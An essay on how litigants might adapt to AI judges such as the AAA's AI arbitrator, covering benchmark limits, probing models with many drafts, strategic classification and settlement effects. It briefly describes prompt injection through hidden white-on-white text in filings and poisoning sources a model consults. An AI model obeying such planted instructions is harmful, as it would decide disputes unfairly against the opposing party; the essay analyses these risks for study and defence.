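# How litigants may adapt to predictable AI judges

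## What it means for parties to adapt to an AI judge

An AI judge is an AI model whose output decides a dispute, either alone or with light human review. Most are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and respond to written prompts with text. Given both sides' statements, the exhibits and the relevant law, such a model can write a reasoned decision. Researchers and developers usually assess the quality of these decisions with a past-case test, in which they give the model disputes that human judges have already decided, with the filings or facts as they stood at the time, and compare its decisions with the judges'.

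The parties to those old disputes wrote for a human reader. Once a model decides live disputes, parties have a reason to write for the model, and perhaps also to keep different records, settle different cases or do business differently. Adaptation is any change in what parties do because they expect a particular decision-maker. Much of it is harmless and some is useful. But a test on past cases includes no adaptation to the model, so a good score may overstate how well the model will decide once people know it is deciding.

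### Where a model decides, or nearly decides

Most official uses of AI in adjudication still leave the decision with a person. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026), an article in the Law Society of Ireland's magazine, mentions IBM's work with German regional courts on systems for tasks ranging from case management to drafting judgments, and British plans for research assistants in the Crown Courts. It also cites Northwestern University research suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools to support their work.

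The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a non-profit that administers private arbitration, in which the parties agree to accept a neutral person's ruling in place of a court's. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), its AI arbitrator became available on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and both parties must opt in. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards, and reported that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

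The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the procedure. The parties upload their position statements, evidence and legal authorities. The tool summarises these, and the parties correct the summaries. It then produces an overview of the whole case, on which the parties can comment. Next, it analyses the key issues and drafts an award, but the parties never see the analysis or the draft. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis, revises the draft where necessary and issues the award.

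Whether this makes the tool an AI judge depends on how often the human arbitrator departs from the draft. The American Arbitration Association states that "a human arbitrator always decides", but its chief technology officer, whom Suttle quotes, says the concept is to "let the AI lead" and have a human review and validate. The tool's first months could not show how often arbitrators depart from its drafts. Quinn Emanuel noted that as of March 2026 it had not yet produced an award, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Still, a party who expects the arbitrator to confirm most drafts already has a reason to write for the model. More people may soon be affected, as Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the AAA anticipates an eventual move into consumer and employment disputes. Those disputes often set a company with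 hundreds of similar cases against a person with one, and the company gains far more from learning how the model behaves.

### The argument in steps

The worry about past-case tests runs like this:

1. A past-case test measures how well a model decides on filings that parties wrote to persuade human judges.
2. Once the model decides real disputes, a party gains by filing whatever persuades the model.
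3. What persuades the model differs in some respects from what persuades a human judge.
4. So the filings that the model receives in use will differ from those in the test, in ways that parties chose for their effect on the model.
5. So the model's test score need not carry over to its use.

The third step matters most. If the model responded only to what a good human judge responds to, writing for the model would just be writing well. The main reason to expect a difference is that a model may rely on a proxy, a feature that stands in for the thing it is meant to judge. Suppose that 100 homeowners have sued their builders. Fifty attached a dated chronology of events, and 40 of them deserved to win. Of the 50 who didn't, 20 deserved to win. A model that finds only for claimants with a chronology decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly and wrongly finds against 10 builders. If claimants learn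 this and all 100 attach a chronology, the model finds for all of them. It then decides 60 cases correctly and wrongly finds against 40 builders.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. The chronology did correlate with merit in the old cases, so a test on past cases would have rewarded the model for using it. The correlation broke down because parties adapted to the model's use of the chronology.

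This conclusion does not establish how large the loss will be, or even that there will be one. If parties adapt by setting out their evidence more clearly, the model may decide better than it did in the test. When both sides adapt, their efforts may also partly offset each other, at least if they have similar skill and money.

### One dispute, four kinds of adaptation

In an invented small claim, a homeowner pays a tiler $2,400 to lay a bathroom floor over electric heating, and four months later the tiles crack. She says he used the wrong adhesive, and wants her money back. He says she switched the heating on too early, and he has a text message he sent the day he finished, telling her to wait two weeks. The tribunal sends the papers to a fixed model, one that does not change between cases, so what worked on it once may work again. A clerk glances over the result and issues it.

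**Choosing and framing facts.** The homeowner opens with photographs of the cracks and the adhesive manufacturer's data sheet. She leaves the text message for the second page, where she explains that she waited sixteen days. She would do the same for a human judge. Lawyers already recommend a few more habits when writing for a model. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's note on the AAA tool, advises parties to organise submissions "with AI readability in mind", with clear headings, exhibits in logical order and concise statements. These habits would help a human reader too. But if she has heard that the model favours claimants who cite a consumer statute in their first paragraph, and she cites one that has no bearing on tiles, she improves her chances of winning without strengthening her case.

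**Probing** a model means submitting many drafts to it, or to a copy of it, to learn which ones win. The homeowner might try forty versions of her statement and file the most successful. If her drafts keep losing until she adds proof of the date she first used the heating, she has found and filled a gap in her evidence that a good lawyer would also have pointed out. If draft 31 wins because it calls the tiler's message "informal", she has found a weakness in the model. She did the same thing in both cases, so it would be hard to justify banning probing altogether, or to enforce a ban on only its misuse.

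A party to arbitration can already test its case in private on much the same system that will later draft the award. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party alone obtain a non-binding simulated decision based on "the same reasoning and analysis" as the AI arbitrator. The association suggests using it to develop a legal or negotiation strategy, and Dechert suggests using it to test a set of case papers. The announcement mentions no cap on the number of runs. This use is not improper, and an early forecast may spare both sides a hopeless case.

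**Prompt injection** means placing text in a document to instruct the AI system that reads it, often hidden from human readers. For example, a litigant might add a line in white type on a white page telling the model to find for him, which a clerk reading the page would not see. Courts have begun to encounter prompt injection in real filings.

**Changing conduct or settling.** The last kind of adaptation happens before anyone files. The tiler lays forty floors a year, and after losing twice he notices that the model gives great weight to signed paperwork. He could start testing each floor for damp before he tiles it and keep the readings, which would give his customers better floors. Or he could have every customer sign a certificate of satisfaction on the day he finishes, before any crack could show. Or he could run the homeowner's complaint through a simulator, see it win, and offer her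 $1,800 to settle, so that the dispute never reaches the tribunal. A test on past cases cannot detect any of these changes, and better test design cannot easily fix that. Even if a researcher rewrote every old filing to suit the model, the cases would still contain the old paperwork, and they would still be the disputes that failed to settle under human judges.

Some of these moves are legitimate persuasion because they give the judge a reason or make one easier to find. Gaming is adaptation that improves a party's chance of winning without improving the merits of its case, meaning the reasons in fact and law that it can put before the judge. The irrelevant statute and the word "informal" are both examples of gaming. Fraud adds deception, as with the hidden instruction or a backdated text message. The border between persuasion and gaming is blurred because human judges also respond to polish,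 and because judges ought to be open to argument. Suttle makes the latter point with the old principle that a judge must hear both sides, which would be pointless if hearing them could not change the result. One rough check is whether the party could comfortably tell the judge why it made a particular change. The homeowner could say that her heating record proves a date, but she would struggle to justify "informal".

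### What sets a fixed model apart from a human judge

Lawyers also study human judges, by reading past rulings and asking colleagues what a particular judge dislikes. Experimenting is much cheaper and safer with a fixed model.

A human judge's blind spots affect only the cases she hears, but a tribunal can run identical copies of a model in every case, so a phrase that works on one copy is likely to work across the whole caseload. A party with access to the model, or to a copy, can also test forty drafts on it in private and at little cost, which nobody could do with a human judge, and the other side need never learn of it. The failed drafts don't count against the party, because a language model, as people ordinarily run it, starts each query with no memory of earlier ones. A human judge who catches a lawyer in a trick remembers it and reads that lawyer's next filing with suspicion.

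These differences hold in principle, but the model's operator can reduce them by logging queries, charging for them, limiting their number or replacing the model from time to time. It can also keep a human reviewer who, unlike the model, remembers. The AAA withholds the draft award, so parties learn less from each real case, though they can recover some of that information by using its simulator.

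### Judge Newsom on manipulation

One US federal judge has directly addressed the worry about manipulation, for a narrower use of language models. In May 2024 the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, a child was hurt, and the parties argued over whether the work was "landscaping" under Snell's insurance policy. The court instead ruled for the insurer because Snell had denied in his insurance application that he did any work on recreational equipment. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed and wrote a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who supports the result). In it, he described asking ChatGPT and Google's Bard for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT's answer was yes, and Bard's was that it depended on the definition.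 Newsom proposed that judges consider such answers alongside dictionaries, but emphasized that he did not want models to decide cases.

Newsom considers two kinds of manipulation. First, lawyers and judges might shop around among models, or adjust their queries, until they get the answer they want. Newsom replies that they can do the same with dictionaries, which nobody has abandoned for that reason. He thinks models are probably less open to such shopping, provided that users disclose their research, as he did. Second, litigants might try to corrupt the text on which models train. He calls this a real concern, particularly since AI companies may themselves be litigants, but not an insurmountable one. Training stops at a cut-off date, so planting text after the fact would be difficult, and a training set of more than 400 billion words is too large for one party to shift unnoticed. A company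 is unlikely to spoil its own product to win one case, and a judge can guard against even that by asking several models. A reply in Lawfare, a legal publication, was more concerned about the companies. It warned that relying on models gives part of the work of interpretation to actors with incentives to manipulate outcomes.

Newsom's answers suit the use he had in mind, in which the judge writes the prompt. With an AI judge, the parties write much of the prompt, because their filings go into it. A training cut-off does not protect against a filing written years later, and its author does not need to outweigh the 400 billion words of training data. Disclosing prompts restrains a judge who shops for answers, but it does not reveal that a party tested forty drafts in private and filed only the last. Asking several models is the answer that works best against parties, since a phrase tuned to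 one model may fail on another.

In the concurrence, Newsom counts it as an advantage that his queries "cost me nothing", and he warns that answers can vary with the wording of the prompt. For a litigant, both features make probing worthwhile. Answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) recounts how Newsom explored this in a second concurrence, in *United States v. Deleon* in September 2024, by putting one query to the models repeatedly. A critic on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, took such variation as a sign that the answers are opinion and not empirical fact. For a party who is probing, the variation is mostly a nuisance. The party can run each draft twenty times and count the wins, much as Newsom had suggested in *Snell* that a researcher might repeat a question and note the percentage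 of answers that agree.

Newsom trusts the training data partly because, he observes, people whose words end up online have little reason to choose them to skew a model. That is plausible for gardening sites and comment threads, but it is not true of litigants, who choose their words for whoever will decide the case.

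## What tests on past cases measure and what they miss

Some researchers compare models with judges by giving both the same invented dispute. Others have a model forecast the results of real disputes, or restore a clause removed from a real contract. Each design holds constant some things that litigants would change if a model were deciding their case.

### A constructed appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, which is a variation on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The appeal has four versions because the defendant is portrayed as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision is either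 consistent with precedent or not. This lets the researchers separate the effect of sympathy from the effect of precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the judges, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o into deciding more like the judges, and they call it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the rules and disregards everything else. According to Tech.co's *Study*, a trade-press summary, GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions and the students did so in 85% of theirs. The sample of judges was small, with 31 judges across four versions, or about eight per version.

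The experiment measures what influences a decision-maker. It has no set of correct answers, so it cannot show who decided better, and Posner doubts that formalism is a virtue. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which he noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also described a second experiment, about which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. In that experiment, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and without error.

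*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* also presents consistency as a strength. It compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional sentencing cases, and finds that the models' sentences vary much less than the judges'. This consistency is fairer to defendants, who should not get longer sentences because of which judge heard their case, but it also makes the models easier for litigants to probe.

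Rapoport and a federal judge point out in a joint article that the model and the judges in the war crimes experiment received the same packet of facts, briefs and summaries. That makes the comparison fair in one sense. But a lawyer who has read the results would write a different brief for GPT-4o. She would replace the passages about her client's character with more on precedent, and her opponent would use his brief to distinguish the precedents she cites.

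### Models on real cases

A different difficulty in experiments with real cases is deciding what counts as a right answer. Researchers usually count the court's own decision as right, which makes the task one of prediction. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued on the merits in the US Supreme Court's term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the conventional metrics overstated their ability. Much of their accuracy about individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological line-up rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

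A good score at predicting a court's decisions is weak evidence that a model can do the court's job, because the score may come from a proxy such as the line-up of justices, which a forecaster may reasonably use but a judge may not. The parties at least cannot alter the line-up, whereas they can alter the chronology in the builders' cases.

Reading a model's reasons may not reveal whether it got the result right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, had three human annotators score the models' legal reasoning and then checked whether the models had predicted the court's decision. Across 60 scored outputs, the correlation between the comprehensiveness of the reasoning and the correctness of the prediction was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sample this small could have missed a modest relationship.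 Still, a person who reviews a model's drafts and approves whatever reads well may approve wrong decisions about as readily as right ones.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, built an answer key that doesn't depend on a court. They took real signed contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and described a situation in which that term would matter. They then asked lay people, practising lawyers and models to predict what the missing term provided. Lay people were right about half the time, which is twice the rate expected by chance, lawyers 59% of the time, and the models 88%. This partly answers a critic of their earlier work, who had objected that no experiment could validate such methods because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. But it does so only for terms that the parties wrote down, and the cases that reach court are often about terms the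 parties never discussed.

The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. When the parties had agreed to something unusual, the models were right about 60% of the time, which was still better than every human group. The gap suggests that in a live dispute, a party with the conventional reading of a contract would start with an advantage, and a party with an unconventional deal would benefit from filling the surrounding text with signs of it. Nobody who drafted the contracts in the experiment had any reason to do that.

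### When the facts come from the judgment

A test on past cases needs a description of each case, and the easiest one to obtain is often the account in the judgment. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies rely on information that became available only with the decision, such as the opinion or the facts as the court found them. They cite *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, by Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), among other works, for this point.

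Suppose the homeowner whose tiles cracked says in her filings that she waited sixteen days before switching on the heating, the tiler says she waited nine, and a human judge believes him. The judgment might then say that the tiler told her to wait two weeks and that she switched the heating on after nine days. A model that reads this has little left to decide. A test that starts from the judgment leaves out the judge's choice between the two accounts, and with it most of the advocacy. It therefore cannot show how the model would handle competing filings, even from parties who have not adapted to the model.

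Lera and colleagues forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record before the final disposition. They updated the forecast at each filing, and their data covered 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and orders. The forecasts were right 61% of the time, while always guessing that the plaintiff would lose would have been right in 44% of the full sample. Forecasts that put the probability of a win or a loss above 90% were right 95–97% of the time. The system is a statistical forecaster rather than an AI judge, and it uses some information about the judge and the law firms. Still, its modest 61% overall accuracy is a useful check on higher scores from studies that give the model the court's own findings.

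Old cases also carry a risk of contamination, meaning that the test material was in the model's training data. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4, which could solve most of a competition website's programming problems from before its training cut-off but failed on later ones. Courts publish many of their judgments online, so a model may likewise have been trained on the decision it is supposed to reach. Using new cases, as Stillwell and Harrington did, largely removes this risk, but it still doesn't test adaptation, since the lawyers in those cases were writing for nine human justices.

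### The claim for Arbitrus.ai

*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) makes the boldest claim, which is that the automated arbitration service Arbitrus.ai performs "just as well as human arbitrators right now" while cutting the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. Gandall and McLaren are selling the service, as chief executive and chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, which owns the technology.

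To support the claim, they ran the system on 100 hypothetical scenarios and graded its opinions. They report no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. These are good results for a drafting tool, but they only measure the quality of the document. An opinion can be complete and well sourced and still find for the wrong party. In the European Court of Human Rights study, the comprehensiveness of the reasoning was almost unrelated to agreement with the court. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, no real party stood to gain or lose money from what the system read.

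Gandall and colleagues treat predictability as a main selling point. They build on Kieffaber's proposal for Judge.ai, a system that would let a person ask whether a planned action is legal under a statute and receive an order that the same system would later follow. Arbitrus.ai does not currently issue such orders, partly because they might conflict with the US ban on partiality in arbitrators. The idea is attractive because most people want to stay out of disputes. A tiler who could find out in advance what warning he must give about underfloor heating would give it.

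An advance ruling is only as good as the description it rests on, and the person asking for the ruling writes that description. By trying different wordings, a tiler could find one that gets him a favourable order without changing how he lays floors. Whether predictability helps therefore depends on what people can predict. Knowing that the model gives weight to damp readings would improve the tiler's floors, but knowing that it gives weight to signed certificates would not.

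### What stays fixed, and for whom

A test on past cases fixes each side's replies, as well as the filings and the set of disputes that reached a decision. It therefore cannot show what happens when one side's lawyer spots a trick and exposes it. If the homeowner cited her statute in a live case, the tiler could point out that it has nothing to do with tiles, and a decent model might then discount it.

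In *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, Joseph Blass uses a concept from computer science to describe what such tests miss. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, so equivalence depends on which outputs someone observes. For example, a dishwasher and washing by hand are equivalent to a child who takes a clean glass from the cupboard the next morning, but not to the parent who does the washing. Blass argues that scholarship on automated judging mostly checks decisions and the reasons for them, and so misses how people would change their dealings with the courts.

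He supports this with examples from human courts. The US Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 aimed to reduce disparities by limiting judges' discretion, but it unexpectedly led most defendants to accept plea deals instead of going to trial. In medical malpractice cases, reformers capped payments for losses such as pain and suffering. Lawyers then developed new ways of calculating economic losses, which the caps did not cover. Total payments still fell, but by less than they otherwise would have. A test that applied the caps to old awards would therefore have overestimated the savings.

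Past-case tests also favour the model because lawyers wrote the filings to persuade human judges, and nobody had yet tried to exploit the model. Lawyers have long studied what persuades human judges, and their filings use what they learned, including any tricks that work on people. The measured accuracy of human judges therefore already reflects the mistakes that clever advocacy led them to make, while the model's score leaves out the mistakes it would make if lawyers aimed their advocacy at it.

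The model's advantage may be smaller than this suggests. Models learn from human writing, so some tricks that work on judges probably work on models too, and those would show up in the test. Filings written for humans might also omit details that a model would have used well, so adaptation could raise its score. The asymmetry is a reason to distrust the size of a model's lead, but it doesn't by itself show that the lead would disappear.

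### How much adaptation would cancel a lead

An ordinary test on past cases treats the judges' decisions as the correct answers, so the judges score 100% by definition and the model can never beat them. To compare the two, suppose instead that everyone agrees on the correct answer in 1,000 cases, and that the model gets 900 right while human judges get 850.

Suppose the model then goes into use, and adapted filings flip 10% of its right decisions and 10% of its wrong ones. That makes 90 of the 900 right decisions wrong and 10 of the 100 wrong decisions right. The model now gets 900 − 90 + 10 = 820 right, 30 fewer than the judges if the judges' score stays the same.

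The loss comes from the fact that an accurate model has many more right decisions to spoil than wrong ones to repair. If *f* is the share of decisions that flip, the number of correct decisions is

900(1 − *f*) + 100*f* = 900 − 800*f*.

This equals 850 when *f* is 50/800, or 6.25%. If the judges had got 880 right, the lead would have been smaller, and a flip rate of 2.5% would have erased it.

Assuming that right and wrong decisions flip at equal rates is pessimistic if much of the adaptation is honest. Suppose that parties who deserve to win use what they know about the model to find gaps in their evidence, so that adapted filings reverse 5% of the right decisions and half of the wrong ones. The model then gets 900 − 45 + 50 = 905 cases right, slightly more than the 900 in the test. Accuracy therefore depends as much on whose cases improve as on how many decisions flip, and a test on past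 cases measures neither. Studies of persuadability come closer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, varies the arguments while holding the facts of the case fixed.

### A predictable judge changes which cases arrive

Even if nobody games the AI model, it may face different cases from those in the test. George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 theory of litigation offers the reason. As Lera and colleagues summarise it, a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of success differ by more than they would save by settling. This happens most often when the dispute is close to the line between winning and losing, so the cases that courts decide are unusually uncertain and do not represent disputes as a whole.

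Taking the homeowner's $2,400 claim to a decision might cost each side $300. If she thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, she values the claim at $1,680, or $1,380 after costs. If the tiler thinks her chance is 40%, he expects to lose $960 and pay $300 in costs, a total of $1,260. She won't accept less than $1,380 and he won't offer more than $1,260, so they go to the tribunal. But if both could run the case through a copy of the model and learned that she wins in 60% of runs, she would accept anything above $1,140 and he would pay anything up to $1,740. They could then settle without either of them having written anything misleading.

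If many easy cases settle this way, the remaining cases are harder on average. Suppose the model got 588 of 600 easy test cases right and 312 of 400 hard ones, or 900 of 1,000 overall. If half of the easy cases now settle, the model decides 700 cases and gets 606 right, so its accuracy falls from 90% to about 87% even though the model hasn't changed. Human judges would also do worse on the harder caseload, so an operator who compared the live figure with the old test score could mistake the change in caseload for a decline in the model.

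A model's mistakes can also affect cases that settle before it decides them, and no count of its decisions will include those cases. For example, if the model wrongly favours claimants who have a certain kind of document, defendants who know this will pay those claimants to settle.

Real litigation fits this theory only loosely. Later work has qualified what one can infer from plaintiffs' win rates. Lera and colleagues also found that settlement was most common among cases of intermediate predictability, although on a simple reading of the theory the most predictable cases should settle most. A cheap tribunal might also attract simple claims that nobody would have paid $100,000 to arbitrate. And if only one side can afford to study the model, the parties' estimates may move further apart. The mix of cases will probably change, but it is harder to say in which direction.

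### Which designs would register adaptation

None of the comparisons with human judges or lawyers described so far could detect parties adapting to a model, because no party stood to gain by adapting. Newer cases or a better answer key would not change that. Evidence of adaptation has to come from cases in which the parties expect a model to decide.

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that a government agency adopting an AI tool reserve a random set of live cases for ordinary human decision and compare the results. They call this prospective benchmarking. The US Social Security Administration, for example, could switch off Insight, a system that flags errors in draft decisions on disability benefits, for a random sample of cases. Engstrom and Ho argue that the comparison would show when regulated parties had learned to beat a model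 trained on older data, and would supply the data to update it. Because the human and automated decisions would come from the same period, a change in the caseload would affect both.

What the comparison reveals for an AI judge depends on when the parties learn who will decide, a detail that their proposal leaves open:

- If the agency draws the reserved cases after filing, the humans read papers that the parties wrote mainly for the model. The agency can also run the model on those cases without using its output, and get two decisions on each. If the two disagree more often as the months pass, parties have probably found something that works on the model and not on people.
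- If the agency draws them before filing, each party writes for the reader it will get. This removes the asymmetry, since both the model and the humans face advocacy aimed at them. But they decide different cases, so the agency needs some independent way to grade both, such as a panel of experts.

Engstrom and Ho acknowledge several weaknesses in the scheme. Human reviewers who have worked with the system may come to decide cases the way it does, so their agreement with it proves little. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard to find its faults, while those who like it may judge it too leniently. Engstrom and Ho suggest using people with long experience from before the system arrived, and having them work in teams. The paper leaves open how many cases to reserve, and whether the scheme works could depend on that number. If a tribunal reserves 50 cases and its judges are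 right 85% of the time, chance could easily move their measured score by five points, which is more than the gap between 850 and 820 in the flip-rate example.

A random reserve would also miss much of what happens before filing. If 95% of cases go to the model, the tiler will keep his records and settle with the model in mind, wherever his own case is sent. To see those effects, a tribunal system would have to introduce the model in some regions and not in others, then compare how many disputes people file, how many they settle and on what terms. Blass's approach can help decide what to compare, because it considers people outside the courtroom whose behaviour might change. It does not measure those changes, and he does not claim that it predicts every unintended consequence.

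Engstrom and Ho observe that agencies have little incentive to look for failures in their own AI tools, and they suggest that Congress, the president or the courts could require or reward benchmarking. A private arbitration provider that uses a test score to sell its AI judge has even less reason to look for failures.

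## Models of gaming a known decision rule

A test on past cases holds the parties' behaviour fixed, whereas strategic classification is the formal study of how people change their features, with some effort or expense, to get a better result from a decision rule. Its usual examples are school admissions, credit scores and spam filters. Its standard model has no opposing party, which is an important difference from litigation, but it shows when a rule can allow for gaming in advance and who is worse off as a result.

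### A jury that moves first

The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so an admissions office might use it to choose pupils. Parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant, who knows the rule, may then alter his features before Jury applies it, though the change subtracts from his payoff. Jury aims to classify Contestant correctly according to his original features, which here means the number of books at home before the parents added more.

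Let *x* stand for Contestant's original features and *y* for the features he might present instead. The rule's verdict *f*(*y*) is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and changing *x* into *y* costs *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant then presents

Δ(*x*) = the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Going from rejection to acceptance raises the verdict from −1 to +1, a gain of 2 for Contestant. If the rule already accepts him, he changes nothing. If not, he finds the lowest-cost change that would get him accepted, and makes it if its cost is less than 2. Jury's score is the probability that the verdict on the altered features, *f*(Δ(*x*)), matches the right answer for the original features.

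Suppose a model scores legal claims from 0 to 100, and its scores are accurate unless claimants game them. A claim deserves to win if its true score is at least 60, and the tribunal announces 60 as its bar. A win is worth 2, and raising a score by 10 points costs 1. A claimant at 45 can reach the bar at a cost of 1.5, so he raises his score and wins. For a claimant at 35 the cost would be 2.5, which is more than a win is worth, so he gives up. At 40 the cost is exactly 2, and the paper assumes that a claimant with nothing to gain leaves his score alone. If 1,000 claims are spread evenly along the scale, 400 deserve to win but about 600 win, and accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

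The tribunal can respond by raising the bar to 80. Claimants will still climb up to almost 20 points, so claims above 60 win, the rest lose, and accuracy returns to 100%. (A claimant at exactly 60 would only break even by climbing, so a careful tribunal would set the bar slightly below 80.) But the 200 claimants with sound claims between 60 and 80 now have to spend money to reach the bar. A claimant at 75 pays 0.5 and one at 62 pays 1.8. Together they spend about 200 to win cases they deserved to win anyway. Claimants also spent about 200 when the bar was at 60, but those claimants had unsound claims.

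Hardt and colleagues' main result extends this to rules with many features. It applies when costs are *separable*, which roughly means that every state has a price and moving between two states costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. Jury can then rank everyone by the price of their state and look for a single cut-off, allowing for how much Contestant will spend to gain 2. Given enough correctly labelled examples, their algorithm efficiently finds a rule whose accuracy is as close as Jury likes to the best any published rule could achieve. For cost functions in general, they prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

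Even the best published rule may perform poorly. Raising the bar worked perfectly in the example because the score measured merit and also cost money to raise. If 10 points cost 0.2 instead of 1, a claimant would add up to almost 100 points to win, and no bar on a scale that stops at 100 could separate sound claims from unsound ones. This is a concern for filings because a language model can redraft one in seconds. The algorithm also needs to know the costs in advance, which a tribunal would have to guess.

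Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Their cost function assigned a high cost to removing a web address or phone number, since the message would lose its purpose, and a tenth of that cost to adding words. With even a small amount of gaming, their rule was more accurate than a support vector machine, a standard method that ignores gaming. This held when they deliberately gave the algorithm inaccurate costs. A mixture of the two methods often balanced accuracy and resistance to gaming better. However, the researchers calculated how a perfectly rational spammer would respond instead of observing real spammers, and they call their cost figures "rather arbitrary". The experiment supports relying on features that are hard to fake, but it gives little idea of how much people would actually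 fake.

### When gaming costs some parties more

Now suppose that half of the 1,000 claimants need twice as much effort to gain each point, perhaps because they have no lawyer or are writing in a second language. They will raise their scores by only 10 points to win. With the threshold at 80, their sound claims that start between 60 and 70 lose. Lowering the threshold lets those claims win, but it also lets unsound claims win when the claimants can raise their scores by 20 points.

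| Bar | Unsound claims that win | Sound claims that lose | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 70 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 75 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 80 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Every bar from 70 to 80 produces 50 wrong decisions, and no other bar produces fewer. The choice within that range affects only who is harmed, so a tribunal that looked only at its accuracy would miss the difference. A bar of 70 harms defendants, who lose to unsound claims from people with ordinary costs, while a bar of 80 harms people with sound claims and high costs.

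*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves a more general result. If two groups are otherwise alike but one faces higher costs, the gap between what deserving people in each group would have to spend to win acceptance never shrinks as the bar rises, and it may grow. In the example, sound claimants with ordinary costs would need to spend 0.125 on average to clear a bar of 70, and those with double costs would need to spend 0.25. At a bar of 80 the figures are 0.5 and 1, so the gap grows from 0.125 to 0.5. One of the paper's illustrations is online popularity, where wealthy people can buy followers and everyone else has to attract them.

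Setting the threshold at 80 for ordinary claimants and 70 for those with double the costs would remove the errors in the example. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) studies rules with a separate threshold for each group and derives bounds on the gap between the groups' costs. A court could hardly announce a lower standard of proof for people without lawyers, but it could reduce their costs directly with clearer forms or free help in filling them in.

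### Moves and countermoves

In the game between Jury and Contestant, each side moves once. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, describe a longer exchange. By their definition, someone whose insurer counts his steps is gaming if he straps the tracker to his dog, but not if he takes up running, which improves his health. They sort gaming into four moves, and each has a counterpart in litigation:

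- **Avoidance** means staying out of the algorithm's reach. A company might refuse to opt in to an AI arbitrator whenever it expects to lose.
- **Altered conduct** means behaving differently to change what the algorithm will see. The tiler does this when he has customers sign certificates of satisfaction on the day he finishes.
- **Altered input** means reporting something false, such as a backdated text message.
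- **Obfuscation** means adding confusing or misleading material. A party might bury a damaging email among ten thousand irrelevant pages.

Some conduct is hard to classify. Bambauer and Zarsky mention litigants who edit a Wikipedia entry before a case to influence the definition the court will use. Judge Newsom was reassured that a party would have to corrupt a great deal of text to shift a model's training, but a single edited page could mislead a model that looks things up while deciding a case.

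The algorithm's designer can respond to gaming by gathering more data, making the model more complex, changing it often, adding randomness, relying on features that people can't easily change, or disclosing less. Hardt and colleagues consider this last option fragile because information about a rule may leak. A decision-maker who has to give reasons has fewer options. Bambauer and Zarsky describe US police guidelines that treated a lone car key, fast-food bags and an air freshener as signs of a drug courier. Drug rings that learned this could add keys and clear out the rubbish. The police could use sniffer dogs, because some drugs smell whatever the driver does. But they could not realistically keep their criteria secret, because they must explain every arrest and most stops and searches. A court that publishes reasoned decisions would have much the same difficulty keeping its criteria secret.

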